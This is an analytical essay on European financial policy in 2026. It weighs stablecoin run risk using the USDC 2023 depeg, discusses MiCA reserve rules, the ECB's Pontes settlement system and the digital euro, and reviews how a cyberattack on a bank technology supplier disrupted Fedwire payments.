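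Small banks can share the cost by using a common supplier, as many already do, but they then risk failing together. The ESAs' oversight of technology companies could help these banks more than another plan of their own, but only if the authorities have designated the supplier as critical, which is unlikely for most small suppliers.

Finally, outsiders can't check the plans, so a bank's customers can't find out whether it delivers on a promise to patch faster. Publishing the plans in full would be reckless, because they presumably describe each bank's weaknesses. But the ECB could publish totals that would be of little use to an attacker, such as how many banks install critical patches within a week and how many take longer than a month. Elderson's figure on the stress-test findings shows that the ECB is sometimes willing to release such totals.

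### Britain and the United States

British authorities moved somewhat earlier and had better information. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May, and a group of firms and authorities published guidance for the industry in June. The annex to Buch's letter lists 13 foreign and international guides for banks to consult, five of them British. The Bank of England also reported on AI risks to finance in early July, around the time of the ESRB's warning, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

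Britain's greater advantage was the AI Security Institute, which could test Mythos itself in April. In May, the Bank of Spain's staff were still treating Anthropic's claims as largely unverified. The EU could read the institute's results but depended on the British government for them.

In the United States, Bessent and Powell met with the heads of large banks seven weeks before the ECB's meeting, but they did not issue a supervisory demand. In July, *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) described the ECB's letter as a preview of what American regulators might eventually require. The letter already applied to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. JPMorganChase therefore owed the ECB a plan for dealing with models like Mythos, to which it had been given early access in New York.

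## Whether confidence in stablecoins can vanish when it is needed

Escrivá's case against stablecoins does not depend on AI. In Roda de Bará, Escrivá said that confidence in a stablecoin's backing "can vanish at the very moment it is most needed". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A stablecoin is a private promise.
2. It keeps its value only while holders trust the assets behind it.
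3. That trust can fail in a crisis.
4. A stablecoin therefore cannot anchor the monetary system.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second and third are claims about how people behave, and several episodes since 2018 are relevant to them. The conclusion is much stronger than the claim that a token can lose part of its value for a weekend, so it needs separate support.

### How the price stays near a dollar

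The stablecoin market was worth close to $300 billion in June 2026, according to *From money market funds to stablecoins*, a speech by ECB Executive Board member Schnabel (2026). Two dollar tokens, USDT and USD Coin (USDC), make up roughly 90% of it. Tether, based in El Salvador, issues USDT, and the American company Circle issues USDC. *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* (Ahmed and Aldasoro, 2025) puts USDT at $186 billion and USDC at about $72 billion in January 2026. All euro stablecoins together come to about €500 million. People still use stablecoins mainly to trade other crypto-assets.

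The supply has been falling since then, and in November it was shrinking at its fastest pace since June 2022 (Daodu, 2026, *Stablecoin Supply Is Shrinking at the Fastest Pace Since June 2022*). A falling supply means issuers are paying out more dollars than they take in, as they should when fewer people want tokens, so the decline isn't necessarily a run.

Issuers destroy the tokens they redeem. Until then, holders can trade them on exchanges, where nobody fixes the price. Traders keep it close to par, the full dollar, because they can profit from any gap. CFA UK's *Stablecoins* describes how this works in both directions. If USDC falls to 99 cents, a trader can buy 10 million tokens for $9.9 million, redeem them with Circle for $10 million and keep $100,000. This buying pushes the price back up. If USDC rises to $1.01, the trader can buy new tokens from Circle for a dollar each and sell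 them, which pushes the price back down.

Issuers usually redeem stablecoins only for a few institutions, and everyone else has to sell on an exchange. *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* (Ma, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) reports that Tether lets only six traders redeem in an average month. An ordinary holder therefore depends on those traders believing that the issuer will pay them.

A trader who pays 99 cents on Saturday for a dollar that arrives on Monday is in effect lending to the issuer over the weekend. A trader who doubts that the issuer can pay on Monday will offer less.

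Confidence in a stablecoin depends on its reserves. Circle holds mainly government debt and short-term loans secured by it. Tether also holds commodities, loans and crypto-assets, which are riskier and harder to sell. Issuers generally pay holders no interest and keep what the reserves earn, so they have a reason to prefer assets that pay more.

### USD Coin in March 2023

The best-documented case of a stablecoin losing par began at Silicon Valley Bank, where Circle kept part of USDC's reserves. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a single day, and regulators took over the bank on the morning of Friday 10 March 2023. Circle had ordered the bank to wire those reserves out on Thursday, according to Roberts (2023), in *Coinbase offered $3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC*, but the transfer did not go through in time.

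*In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) uses blockchain records and exchange prices to reconstruct what followed. Redemptions rose sharply on Friday, hours before Circle disclosed, at about 10 p.m. in New York, that $3.3 billion was stuck at the bank. Redemptions then almost stopped for the weekend because, Circle said, it depended on banking hours. Holders who wanted dollars had to sell to each other. Trading reached nearly $2 billion an hour on Saturday, and the price fell to 86 cents. *Stablecoins and the future of money* (Lagarde, 2026) gives the low as 87.7 cents. Prices differ between exchanges, so both figures may be right.

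On Saturday, Circle promised to cover any shortfall, using outside money if necessary. The promise supported the price but did not bring it back to a dollar. On Sunday evening, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announced that they would protect all the bank's depositors. The price rose sharply and returned to a dollar once Circle resumed redemptions on Monday. By Wednesday, Circle had redeemed $3.8 billion of tokens.

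A company that held a million USDC and had to pay wages on Saturday could have raised only about $877,000 by selling at the lowest price, but it would have got the full $1 million if it could have waited until Monday. Only people who needed dollars during the crisis lost money, which fits Escrivá's phrase well.

Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firm Circle Reveals $3.3 Billion Exposure to Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) put USDC's total reserves at about $40 billion, as did a Circle statement that CoinDesk (2023) quoted. Circle's *$3.3 Billion of USDC Reserve Risk Removed, Dollar De-peg Closes* (2023) gives a more exact breakdown of $32.4 billion in Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt, and $9.7 billion in cash, for a total of $42.1 billion. The $3.3 billion stuck at Silicon Valley Bank was therefore 8.25% of the rounded total and 7.8% of the more exact one.

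The trouble also spread to Dai, a stablecoin with no money at Silicon Valley Bank. People create Dai by borrowing it against crypto-assets worth more than the loan. To keep Dai's price steady, MakerDAO, the organisation behind it, ran an automatic facility that exchanged one USDC for one Dai. When USDC fell, traders swapped about $1 billion of it for Dai on each of two days, so Dai fell as well. Similar facilities spread the pressure to two smaller coins, one of which dropped to about 91 cents. MakerDAO's members approved limits on the exchange in about two hours, but their own rules delayed the change by 48 hours, and by then the worst was over.

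### Why it pays to leave early

Suppose that Circle had never recovered the $3.3 billion, and take total reserves as $40 billion. Every 100 tokens would then have had $91.75 behind them. If half the holders redeem first at par, they take $50. That leaves $41.75 for the other 50 tokens, or 83.5 cents each. In general, if *s* is the share of reserves lost and *f* the fraction of tokens that the issuer redeems at par, the amount left for each remaining token, in dollars, is

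(1 − *s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Holders who redeem first | Left for each remaining token |
|---|---|
| None | 91.75 cents |
| 25% | 89 cents |
| 50% | 83.5 cents |
| 75% | 67 cents |
| 90% | 17.5 cents |

If all holders shared the loss equally, each would lose 8.25 cents per token. But a holder who expects others to redeem does better by redeeming first, because every redemption increases the loss for those who stay. This incentive can turn a loss into a run, and joining the run can be rational even for someone who thinks the reserves are mostly sound.

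The example is a worst case, because depositors usually get back part of their money from a failed bank. Circle's owners could also have absorbed some of the loss, but the company's equity was only $0.34 billion at the end of 2023, about a tenth of the amount at stake.

The actual low of 87.7 cents was below 91.75 cents, so some people sold for less than they would have received if Circle had lost the entire deposit and shared the loss equally. According to the formula, 87.7 cents corresponds to a total loss of the deposit with about a third of holders redeeming first. The price alone doesn't show whether sellers feared something like that, worried about Circle's other banks, or needed cash when few people were buying.

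Ma and colleagues modeled the incentive to leave early and found a trade-off between price stability and the risk of a run. If an issuer lets more traders redeem, they close price gaps faster and the token is steadier from day to day. But holders can then sell at a better price, which makes a run more likely. An issuer whose reserves are hard to sell therefore has a reason to admit only a few traders, as Tether does.

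Using data from September 2021, they estimated the probability of a run at 2.50% for USDT and 2.13% for USDC, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Eighteen months later, the run hit USDC, the coin with the slightly lower estimate. One run doesn't disprove the estimates, but small differences between them are not a good basis for choosing a coin. Zhang says in Chicago Booth's *How to Make Cryptocurrencies More Stable* that there are no good comparable estimates for banks, so the figures don't show that stablecoins are more prone to runs than banks.

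*Information Structures in Stablecoin Markets* (2024) models holders who each have some private information about the coin and also see whether a large sale has occurred. In the model, a visible large sale adds to the selling pressure, whatever the seller's motive. This concern is realistic because anyone can watch large transfers on a public blockchain.

### Other losses of par

The most recent case is USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. The trouble began when another of the company's tokens, WLFI, lost more than half its value in a day, according to Crypto With Block's *WLFI Crashes 50%, USD1 Dips Below $1* (2026). To save a loan backed by WLFI, the company sold other crypto-assets at a loss and borrowed its own stablecoin, according to White's *Trump's crypto company scrambles to save a loan* (2026).

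On Saturday 28 November 2026, USD1 fell to about 94 cents. It stayed at least half a cent away from a dollar for roughly two hours, according to StableRadar's *USD1 (World Liberty Financial)*. The trading firm Jump Crypto bought tokens below a dollar and redeemed them at face value, as EconoTimes' *Jump Crypto Redeems More Than 43.26 Million USD1* (2026) reported. Redemption is meant to support the price in this way. It was available that Saturday and the price recovered within hours, whereas USDC's redemptions had stopped and its price took two days to recover. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that keeping redemption open matters a great deal.

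Lagarde notes that USDT also fell to about 90 cents on some platforms in October 2018, although both large coins usually trade within 1% of a dollar. TerraUSD, which collapsed in May 2022, relied on an algorithm instead of reserves, so its collapse is weak evidence about coins like USDC.

In some crises, people rush into stablecoins. USDT rose slightly above a dollar in March 2023 while USDC was falling, even though Ma and colleagues had found USDT's reserves less liquid than USDC's in 2021. In January 2026, after the US attack on Venezuela, demand pushed USDT to about $1.40 on some exchanges where individuals trade directly.

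Escrivá's third premise is therefore true of some crises but not all. Confidence in a stablecoin is most likely to fail when the crisis affects its own issuer or reserves. But a price of $1.40 is not very reassuring either, because someone who pays that much for a dollar token loses 40 cents when the price returns to $1.

### Money market funds and the Treasury market

Schnabel compared stablecoins with money market funds, which also hold short-term, relatively safe assets and aim to pay investors back at or near par. In September 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, one such fund, the Reserve Primary Fund, could no longer pay investors back at that value. Investors pulled $400 billion out of one class of these funds within two weeks, and short-term lending markets froze.

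The comparison with money market funds supports Escrivá's second and third premises, because the funds were private promises that people trusted until a shock hit. A stablecoin run could be even faster, since holders can trade tokens at any hour while the reserve assets may take a day or two to sell and settle. But money market funds are still a large and useful part of the financial system. The risk of runs was a reason to regulate them, and Schnabel reached the same conclusion about stablecoins.

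A run could also affect people who own no stablecoins. The two largest issuers held $153 billion of Treasury bills at the end of 2025, and in a run they might have to sell many of them at once. Ahmed and Aldasoro used daily data on six dollar stablecoins from January 2021 to March 2025 to estimate how strongly money flowing into stablecoins affects the yield on these bills.

A simple comparison of stablecoin flows and government debt yields would be misleading, because yields also affect the demand for stablecoins. It would make the effect of the flows look about as large as a typical interest rate cut by the Federal Reserve. Ahmed and Aldasoro therefore looked only at flows they could link to booms and busts specific to crypto markets, which are unlikely to affect government debt in other ways.

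They found that an inflow of $3.5 billion over five days lowered the yield on three-month bills by 2.5 to 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The effect was 5 to 8 basis points when bills were scarce, and not statistically significant when they were plentiful.

A run would cause outflows, and the evidence on their effects is weaker. The original May 2025 version of *Stablecoins and safe asset prices* reported that outflows raised yields by 6 to 8 basis points. The February 2026 revision drops that estimate and warns that forced sales could have larger effects than the main results suggest, because those results come mostly from a period when the market was growing.

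If holders redeemed half of all USDT, Tether would have to raise about $93 billion. As a rough estimate, if the effects of 3.5 and 8 basis points scale in proportion to sales, selling that amount in bills would raise yields by about 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. That would be a severe shock to short-term borrowers. But the price of a three-month bill falls by only about a quarter of the rise in its yield, so Tether would lose roughly 0.2% to 0.5% on the bills it sold.

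The actual loss could be larger if buyers disappeared, but Treasury bills still seem less likely to cause a large shortfall in the reserves than uninsured bank deposits or Tether's loans and crypto-assets.

### Bank deposits have a similar weakness

Defenders of stablecoins can fairly point out that the 2023 run started at a bank. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew about as much in one day as USDC's total reserves. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, concluded that digital currencies need banks that hold full reserves, to protect tokens from the risks of ordinary banking.

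Escrivá's premises also describe a current account, which is a private promise that depends on trust, and that trust can fail in a crisis. Researchers rely on this similarity. *Who Restores the Peg* (2026) models how traders react when a stablecoin loses par, using an approach that others had already applied to bank runs.

A stablecoin can have safer assets than a bank, because Treasury bills are much easier to sell than mortgages or business loans. But when trust fails, insurance covers small bank deposits and a solvent bank can borrow from the central bank. Stablecoin issuers have no such lender of last resort. Du and colleagues also point out that closing a bank temporarily can stop a run, but suspending a stablecoin's redemptions can't, because holders can still sell it to each other. In 2023, the suspension made the fall in price worse.

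The way the USDC episode ended fits Escrivá's view that private money needs a public guarantor. The authorities protected a bank's depositors, who happened to include Circle. But the bank's other uninsured depositors needed the same protection, so the episode does not show that stablecoins are more fragile than uninsured deposits.

Without the rescue, the pressure on USDC might have continued or grown. Even with it, Circle's cash at banks fell from $11.5 billion on 6 March to $3.7 billion on 31 March. Private money might have helped instead. According to Roberts, the crypto exchange Coinbase offered Circle $3 billion, which would have covered most of the money stuck at the bank. It is hard to know whether that would have calmed holders, because the authorities acted first.

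### Whether better reserves would solve the problem

Lawmakers have tried to make runs less likely by regulating reserves. The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 allows issuers to hold Treasury securities only if they mature within 93 days. Such securities lose little value when interest rates rise, so an issuer can sell them quickly with little loss. But the maturity limit would not have helped Circle in 2023, because the reserves at risk were cash deposits at a bank.

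The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires issuers to keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits. The minimum rises to 60% for issuers that the rules class as significant, mainly because their tokens or reserves exceed €5 billion. The rest must be in low-risk assets that are easy to sell, such as government bonds. An issuer can normally use deposits at once. The rule also keeps money in the banking system, where banks can lend it.

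But the rule recreates the exposure that hit USDC. Circle had only 23% of its reserves in cash and used six banks. If a significant issuer spread 60% of its reserves evenly over six banks, it would have 10% at each, more than the 8.25% Circle had at Silicon Valley Bank. It would need at least eight banks to get below Circle's share. Schnabel acknowledged that the requirement could expose stablecoins to bank failures. A run on a stablecoin could also hurt banks, because the issuer would have to withdraw its deposits. For now, the 60% minimum matters little, because all euro stablecoins together come to about a tenth of the €5 billion threshold.

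Lagarde described another gap, which arises when an EU company and a foreign company jointly issue the same token, because MiCA covers only the EU company. In a run, holders would probably go to the EU company, partly because MiCA bans redemption fees. Suppose the EU company issued 10 of every 100 tokens and holds reserves for those 10. If holders ask it to redeem 30 tokens, it can redeem only 10 unless its foreign partner sends more money.

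A more radical solution would be to let issuers keep their reserves at the ECB. Reichlin, Sangers and Zettelmeyer, whose proposal Schnabel mentions, want to allow this and reduce the share of reserves that issuers must hold in bank deposits. If a euro stablecoin had all its reserves at the ECB, *s* in the formula would be zero. Each remaining token would then be backed by a full euro however many holders had redeemed theirs, so nobody would gain by redeeming first.

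Some dangers would remain, including theft, faulty software and an issuer creating more tokens than its reserves could cover. But holders would have much less reason to start the kind of run that Escrivá described. His phrase "by their nature" is therefore too strong if it means that every stablecoin must be at risk of losing par. The risk depends on what the issuer holds, and on who can redeem tokens and when.

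### Losing par and failing as an anchor

The phrase is easier to defend as a claim about anchors, since an anchor is what other kinds of money convert into. When USDC fell to 87.7 cents, people could tell something was wrong only by comparing it with a dollar. Circle promises to pay dollars for USDC, so USDC can't also be what makes a dollar worth a dollar. That would be true even if USDC had never lost par. A stablecoin with all its reserves at the central bank would be much safer, but the central bank's money would still be the anchor.

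This argument doesn't depend on the third premise. It is also a much milder criticism of stablecoins than Escrivá's wording suggests, because bank deposits don't anchor the system either, and most people are happy to pay with them.

Public ownership alone doesn't make money a reliable anchor. Schnabel recalled the Bank of Amsterdam, a public deposit bank whose money was a leading international currency for more than a century. The currency declined when people lost confidence in the assets behind it. Escrivá's contrast between private promises and central banks is therefore incomplete, because confidence depends on what backs the money as well as who issues it.

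Escrivá may also have meant, more practically, that large markets should not rely on stablecoins for final payment. Past runs on stablecoins are important to that claim. Suppose a bank sold bonds on Friday 10 March 2023 and accepted $100 million in USDC. If it had to pay another bank in dollars on Saturday, selling the USDC at its lowest price would have raised only about $88 million. The second bank might then have been unable to pay a third.

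Such episodes have been rare and, for coins with reserves, brief. Someone who uses stablecoins to trade crypto-assets may reasonably accept that risk, but it is much harder to accept in a system like T2, where one bank's missing payment can leave others short of funds on the same day.

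## What a central bank can and cannot guarantee

Escrivá presented the central bank as the alternative to stablecoins, saying that new technologies need to rely on it as the "ultimate guarantor". A guarantor normally pays when somebody else defaults, which central banks seldom promise to do. His phrase covers at least four functions: supplying the asset banks use for final settlement of their debts, keeping different forms of money exchangeable at par, lending as a last resort, and keeping inflation low.

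### One payment between two banks

Suppose a bakery in Seville owes a mill in Burgos €10,000 for flour. They use different banks, and the bakery sends the money as an urgent transfer through T2.

As with the rent payment, the banks settle in central bank money, so the mill's bank doesn't have to rely on the bakery's bank surviving. The central bank can always supply this money because it creates euros.

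The mill also expects its €10,000 to be worth €10,000, whichever bank the money came from. This principle, that a euro is worth the same whoever issued it, is called the singleness of money. It holds because every bank promises to convert deposits into central bank money at par, and people rarely have reason to doubt the promise. If the bakery paid with 10,000 tokens trading at 98 cents each, the mill would receive only €9,800 worth, and they would have to argue about who bears the loss. Twenty such tokens floating against each other would have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 exchange rates, which people wouldn't need to track if all 20 converted into central bank money at par.

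Suppose the bakery's bank has to pay out €500 million that afternoon but has only €300 million in its T2 account. It owns €1 billion of good bonds that it can't sell before closing time. The central bank lends it the missing €200 million against some of the bonds, and the bakery's payment goes through. The bank still has to repay the loan, so borrowing helps only if the bank is solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes. Lending to an insolvent bank mostly postpones its failure, and may let well-informed depositors withdraw their money at the expense of the rest.

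How much the mill can buy with the money depends on inflation. At 2% a year, the ECB's target, €10,000 will buy in ten years what about €8,200 buys today. At 8%, it will buy what about €4,600 buys today. The mill would receive its full €10,000 in both cases, so a promise of par is worth much less unless it comes with a promise to keep inflation low.

Other institutions deal with some of the things that could go wrong:

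| Problem | Who deals with it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's bank is solvent but short of cash | Central bank | Lends against collateral |
| The bank fails while holding the bakery's deposit | Deposit insurer | Repays up to €100,000 per depositor at each bank |
| The bank's losses threaten other banks | Government | May provide capital or guarantees, at taxpayers' risk |
| Money loses value | Central bank | Raises interest rates |
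| T2 or the bank's computers stop | Whoever operates them | Repairs them or switches to a backup |

Deposit insurance and government rescues absorb losses, while central banks try to avoid them by lending only to solvent banks and taking collateral. This distinction can become less clear in a crisis, as it did when the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer acted together to protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors.

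Escrivá was probably referring mainly to settlement and par. Just before using the phrase, he endorsed keeping central bank money as "the basic anchor of our payment system". He also talked at length about credibility on inflation, but never suggested lending to stablecoin issuers or covering their losses.

### Lagarde's keynote

Escrivá's remarks on payments relied on the keynote Lagarde had given in Roda de Bará the day before. She argued that people who praise stablecoins confuse a monetary function with a technological one, and that Europe has better ways to get the benefits of both.

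The monetary function is to extend a currency's reach. Stablecoins let people abroad send dollars without going through a chain of banks, and hold them without hoarding cash or opening a brokerage account. Lagarde cited estimates that stablecoin flows, measured against GDP, already come to about 7.7% in Latin America and 6.7% across the Middle East and Africa. Cross-border payments between businesses make up around 60% of stablecoin payments, but those stablecoin transactions are only 0.01% of all payments between businesses worldwide. The cost of converting ordinary money into stablecoins and back can also cancel out the savings on fees.

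The technological function is to supply cash for markets in tokenised assets. If a bond exists as a token on a blockchain, software can swap it for a cash token in a single step that either completes on both sides or doesn't happen, which is called atomic settlement. T2S already protects trades in ordinary securities in a similar way, but Lagarde pointed out that blockchains can also combine issuance, trading, settlement and safekeeping in one place and automate interest payments. She conceded that, for now, only stablecoins can reliably serve as cash in these markets on a large scale.

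The market for tokenised traditional assets on public blockchains is small, but it grew from $5.5 billion to about $27 billion in the year to March 2026.

Close to 98% of stablecoins are in dollars, and a common argument is that Europe should promote euro stablecoins to keep up. Lagarde accepted that these could bring some benefits, such as cheaper borrowing for euro-area governments, which foreign buyers of the tokens would indirectly finance. But she thought two drawbacks outweighed the benefits. One is the risk of runs, and she gave USD Coin in 2023 as an example.

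The other drawback concerns bank lending. Suppose a household moves €1,000 from its bank account into a euro stablecoin. Under MiCA, the issuer must hold at least €300 of that in bank deposits and can buy government bonds with the rest. The €300 comes back to the banks as part of a large deposit from a single company, which may withdraw it at short notice. Banks that lose many small, stable deposits this way may lend less, and the ECB's interest rate decisions then have less effect on firms and households. Lagarde argued that this matters more in Europe than in the United States, where companies can more easily borrow from investors instead of banks.

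This mechanism is plausible, but it requires people to move deposits on a large scale. Euro stablecoins are still far too small for that, so the risk is a reason to be careful about promoting them rather than a current problem. The digital euro could also draw money out of banks, which is why the ECB plans to cap how much each person can hold.

Lagarde preferred to strengthen the euro's international role through integrated capital markets and, over time, a larger supply of safe euro assets. Those would help more than a new token, but the EU has been trying to integrate its capital markets since 2015. A supporter of euro stablecoins could fairly reply that she compared an instrument available now with reforms that may take another decade.

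Her argument about technology is stronger. Europe's markets are badly fragmented. In 2023 the EU had 14 clearing houses and 32 securities depositories, while the United States had two clearing houses and one depository. Shared ledgers could help to connect Europe's markets, but if each platform used a different private token as cash, the tokens would divide them again. And if a token can fall below par, a seller may receive less than the agreed price even when the trade settles correctly. She therefore wanted central bank money available on the new platforms, alongside stablecoins and tokenised bank deposits.

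### Pontes and Appia

The Eurosystem is building this in two parts. Pontes connects existing blockchain platforms to TARGET, and Appia is a longer project for an integrated European market in tokenised assets, which Lagarde said should be in place by 2028. The Governing Council, on which Escrivá sits, committed to both in July 2025 (ECB, 2026), so in his speech he was endorsing a programme that was already under way.

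Pontes opened on 21 September 2026, as planned. The ECB's *Pontes*, an introduction to the system, describes two ways to pay. A bank that buys a tokenised bond can use cash tokens on the Eurosystem's ledger or pay directly in T2. A protocol called Hash-Link connects the payment to the delivery of the bond, so both go through or neither does. With either method, payment becomes final only when the transaction completes in T2.

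In 2024 trials, participants settled about €1.6 billion in 50 transactions across nine jurisdictions. T2 settles that much in a little over a minute on an average day, so the trials showed that the connection works but not that it can handle heavy use.

Only institutions that can use T2 can take part directly, which excludes the bakery and the mill. To encourage adoption, initial users pay only a one-off joining fee, according to Ledger Insights' *As ECB’s Pontes DLT settlement nears launch*. Operating hours will gradually extend to 22.5 hours per business day. The Eurosystem hopes to offer a round-the-clock service in several currencies by mid-2028; until then, stablecoins have an advantage on weekends.

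It's not entirely clear how permanent the first version of Pontes is. Ledger Insights' *Europe’s wCBDC Project Pontes drops pilot label* reported that the Eurosystem had quietly stopped calling the launch a pilot, but the ECB's July slides (2026) still use the word. Banks care about this because the 2024 trials ended without a service to replace them, and few will rebuild their systems for another experiment. The ECB has given them some reassurance by promising to invest some of its own funds in tokenised securities through Pontes, as Euronews' *ECB launches 'Pontes' to settle tokenised assets in central bank money* (2026) reported.

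### The digital euro

Pontes serves financial institutions. The digital euro, which is meant for the public, is much further from launch. On 23 June, the European Parliament's economic committee voted to back the project, opening the way to negotiations with the member states. The EPP Group welcomed the vote in *Protect cash and embrace the digital Euro* (2026).

Those negotiations ended without agreement at 4:30 in the morning on 19 November, after more than 14 hours, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026). The negotiators could not agree on whether people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise should have access to digital euro services. They discussed, for example, the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. This is an example of Escrivá's choke point, because a foreign government can put pressure on a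 person in Europe if the companies that handle payments there have to obey it. The negotiators also discussed what merchants should pay and how to divide the costs, and they agreed to meet again.

The Eurosystem aims to be ready to issue a digital euro in 2029 if the law passes by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reported that in November Piero Cipollone, the ECB Executive Board member in charge of the project, urged lawmakers to meet that deadline. An ECB official said Lagarde's early departure would not delay the project, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026).

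Technical work on the digital euro continues in the meantime. On 2 December the ECB published its *Digital euro progress report* (2026). It confirms a pilot in the second half of 2027 with 36 payment companies and 19 national central banks, according to Basis Desk's *ECB Sets 2027 Digital Euro Pilot in Progress Report* (2026). Banknotes are still the only central bank money the public can hold.

### The case for private money

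The US administration considers stablecoins good for the dollar. In a fact sheet that Lagarde quoted, the White House described the GENIUS Act as a way to secure "the continued global dominance of the U.S. dollar" and demand for US government debt. Many users abroad also benefit. At 50% inflation, local cash loses a third of its value in a year, so a saver may sensibly prefer a dollar token even if it could lose 12% in a weekend.

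But this doesn't contradict Escrivá's claim about anchors, since the tokens are still promises of dollars. The dispute is over which central bank's money people use. That matters to other countries because their central banks have little influence over the economy if people save and set prices in dollars.

European banks that want to issue euro stablecoins argue that companies trading tokenised assets need cash tokens now and will get used to dollar tokens if Europe offers none. A bank that issues its own token already has capital, a supervisor and access to central bank loans. USD Coin's holders had none of these protections in 2023. Pontes doesn't serve a manufacturer that wants to pay a supplier automatically on a Sunday.

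Lagarde only partly disagrees with these banks. She opposed promoting euro stablecoins as a strategy, but expected MiCA-compliant euro tokens to circulate alongside tokenised deposits. She also predicted that once central bank money is available on the new platforms, markets "will have no reason to rely on a foreign private substitute by default". That seems too confident, because traders often stay with the instrument that everyone else uses, and dollar tokens have a lead of several years. The banks have the better argument about timing, though Lagarde is more convincing on what their tokens should convert into.

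The digital euro prompted a similar dispute. Fernando Navarrete, the Spanish conservative who steered the law through the Parliament's committee, argued that private payment services should come first, according to Agence Europe's *Fernando Navarrete recommends using private solutions to implement digital euro*. He thought they could strengthen Europe's independence in payments. Private services could reduce reliance on American card companies, and they might arrive sooner than 2029. Agence Europe also reported that Cipollone told members of the Parliament that everything has to be "anchored in central bank money", but he was answering a question about financial markets. That is a good reason for Pontes but a weaker one for a digital euro, because a private payment service can also settle in central bank money, as ordinary bank transfers do.

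Some economists go further and think private money can be sound without a central bank. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1970s that competing issuers would have to keep their money stable or lose their customers. Defenders of this view often point to Scotland in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, where private banks issued their own notes and came to accept each other's at par. This is good evidence that the singleness of money doesn't always require a central bank. But the notes were promises to pay in gold or silver coin, so their value depended on an outside anchor. Hayek wanted private money without one, and no country has tried that on a large scale.

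A more personal criticism is that central banks are defending their own position. They earn income from issuing banknotes, run payment systems that private firms could compete with, and help shape the rules for those firms. The ECB is now the operator, promoter and customer of Pontes. An official in that position will naturally find reasons to keep central bank money at the centre.

The criticism is a good reason to examine central bankers' claims closely, but it can't show that the claims are false. USD Coin did fall below par, whether or not the ECB's president had an interest in mentioning it. Central banks also pass most of their profits to governments, and Pontes lets private platforms compete to handle the trading. The criticism is most persuasive where Lagarde and Escrivá made predictions or general claims without evidence, such as the claim that no private instrument can substitute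 for what central banks provide.

### When the payment system breaks

Escrivá's other claim concerned attacks on infrastructure, where a central bank's guarantee is weaker. Its loans can help a bank that is short of cash, but not one that has plenty of cash and no means of sending it.

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) describes a case of this kind. Attackers broke into a company that provided core technology to more than 50 American banks and other institutions. The company took its systems offline to limit the damage, and for several days its customers could not send payments in the usual way over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's counterpart to T2. Kotidis and Schreft, who both worked at the Federal Reserve, had access to confidential records of individual payments. They don't name the company or give the date of the attack.

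They compared how much the affected banks and other banks sent to the same recipient on the same day, and how this had changed since the previous week. If the economy or the recipient's business had caused the change, both groups should have shown it. The estimated falls in the affected banks' payments, relative to other banks, were:

| | First day | Middle days | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 33% | 13% | 11% |
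| Value of payments | 46% | 20% | 18% |

The affected banks normally sent 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so a fall of 46% disrupted about 0.32% of the total. This may be somewhat too low, because in the unadjusted data these banks sent 72% less value on the first day than a week earlier, which would amount to 0.5% of the total. The model probably gives a smaller figure because it uses logarithms, which can't measure the change for a pair of banks whose payments stopped completely. Even 0.5% is a small part of the system, though the disruption was serious for the banks' customers.

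The affected banks' balances at the Federal Reserve rose by 16% relative to those of other banks, because money kept coming in while little went out, so they did not need a loan. The shortage appeared at the banks waiting for their payments. In an example from Kotidis and Schreft, a bank has $50, expects $100 from each of two others and has to pay out $200. If one of the two can't send its $100, the bank is $50 short, although nobody has attacked it.

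The Federal Reserve helped in three ways, and the most useful was probably one it had prepared beforehand. Banks can send Fedwire payments more slowly through a website or by telephone, usually with no more than three payments per call. Without these options, the affected banks could have sent nothing, and the disruption would have been more than twice as large. But banks needed advance authorisation and had to prove their identity, and many were slow to switch. Normally 93% of the affected banks sent at least one payment a day, but only 74% did so on the first day of the attack.

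The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. This did not increase the number of payments by much, but banks used the time for their largest ones. The value of payments fell 46% on the first day, or 51% counting only those made during normal hours.

Finally, it lent money. Small banks waiting for payments became more likely to borrow from it, especially if they had low reserves. The effect was modest. If it is proportional to the share of incoming payments that a bank normally received from the affected banks, a small bank with a 15% share was about half a percentage point more likely to borrow on the first day. Larger banks borrowed in the market, and the largest used their own reserves.

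Kotidis and Schreft concluded that these measures stopped the problem from spreading to a third group of banks, but the evidence for that is thinner than for the rest. Banks that were waiting for money did send less on the first day, and the estimated fall was about the same size with and without the evening hours. It was statistically significant without them and narrowly missed the threshold with them, which is only weak evidence that there was no fall.

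In their 2023 draft, Kotidis and Schreft found that a bank's size made almost no difference to how well it coped, but the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) concluded that large banks did better. If so, small banks, which European authorities worried about in 2026, may need more help with their emergency procedures.

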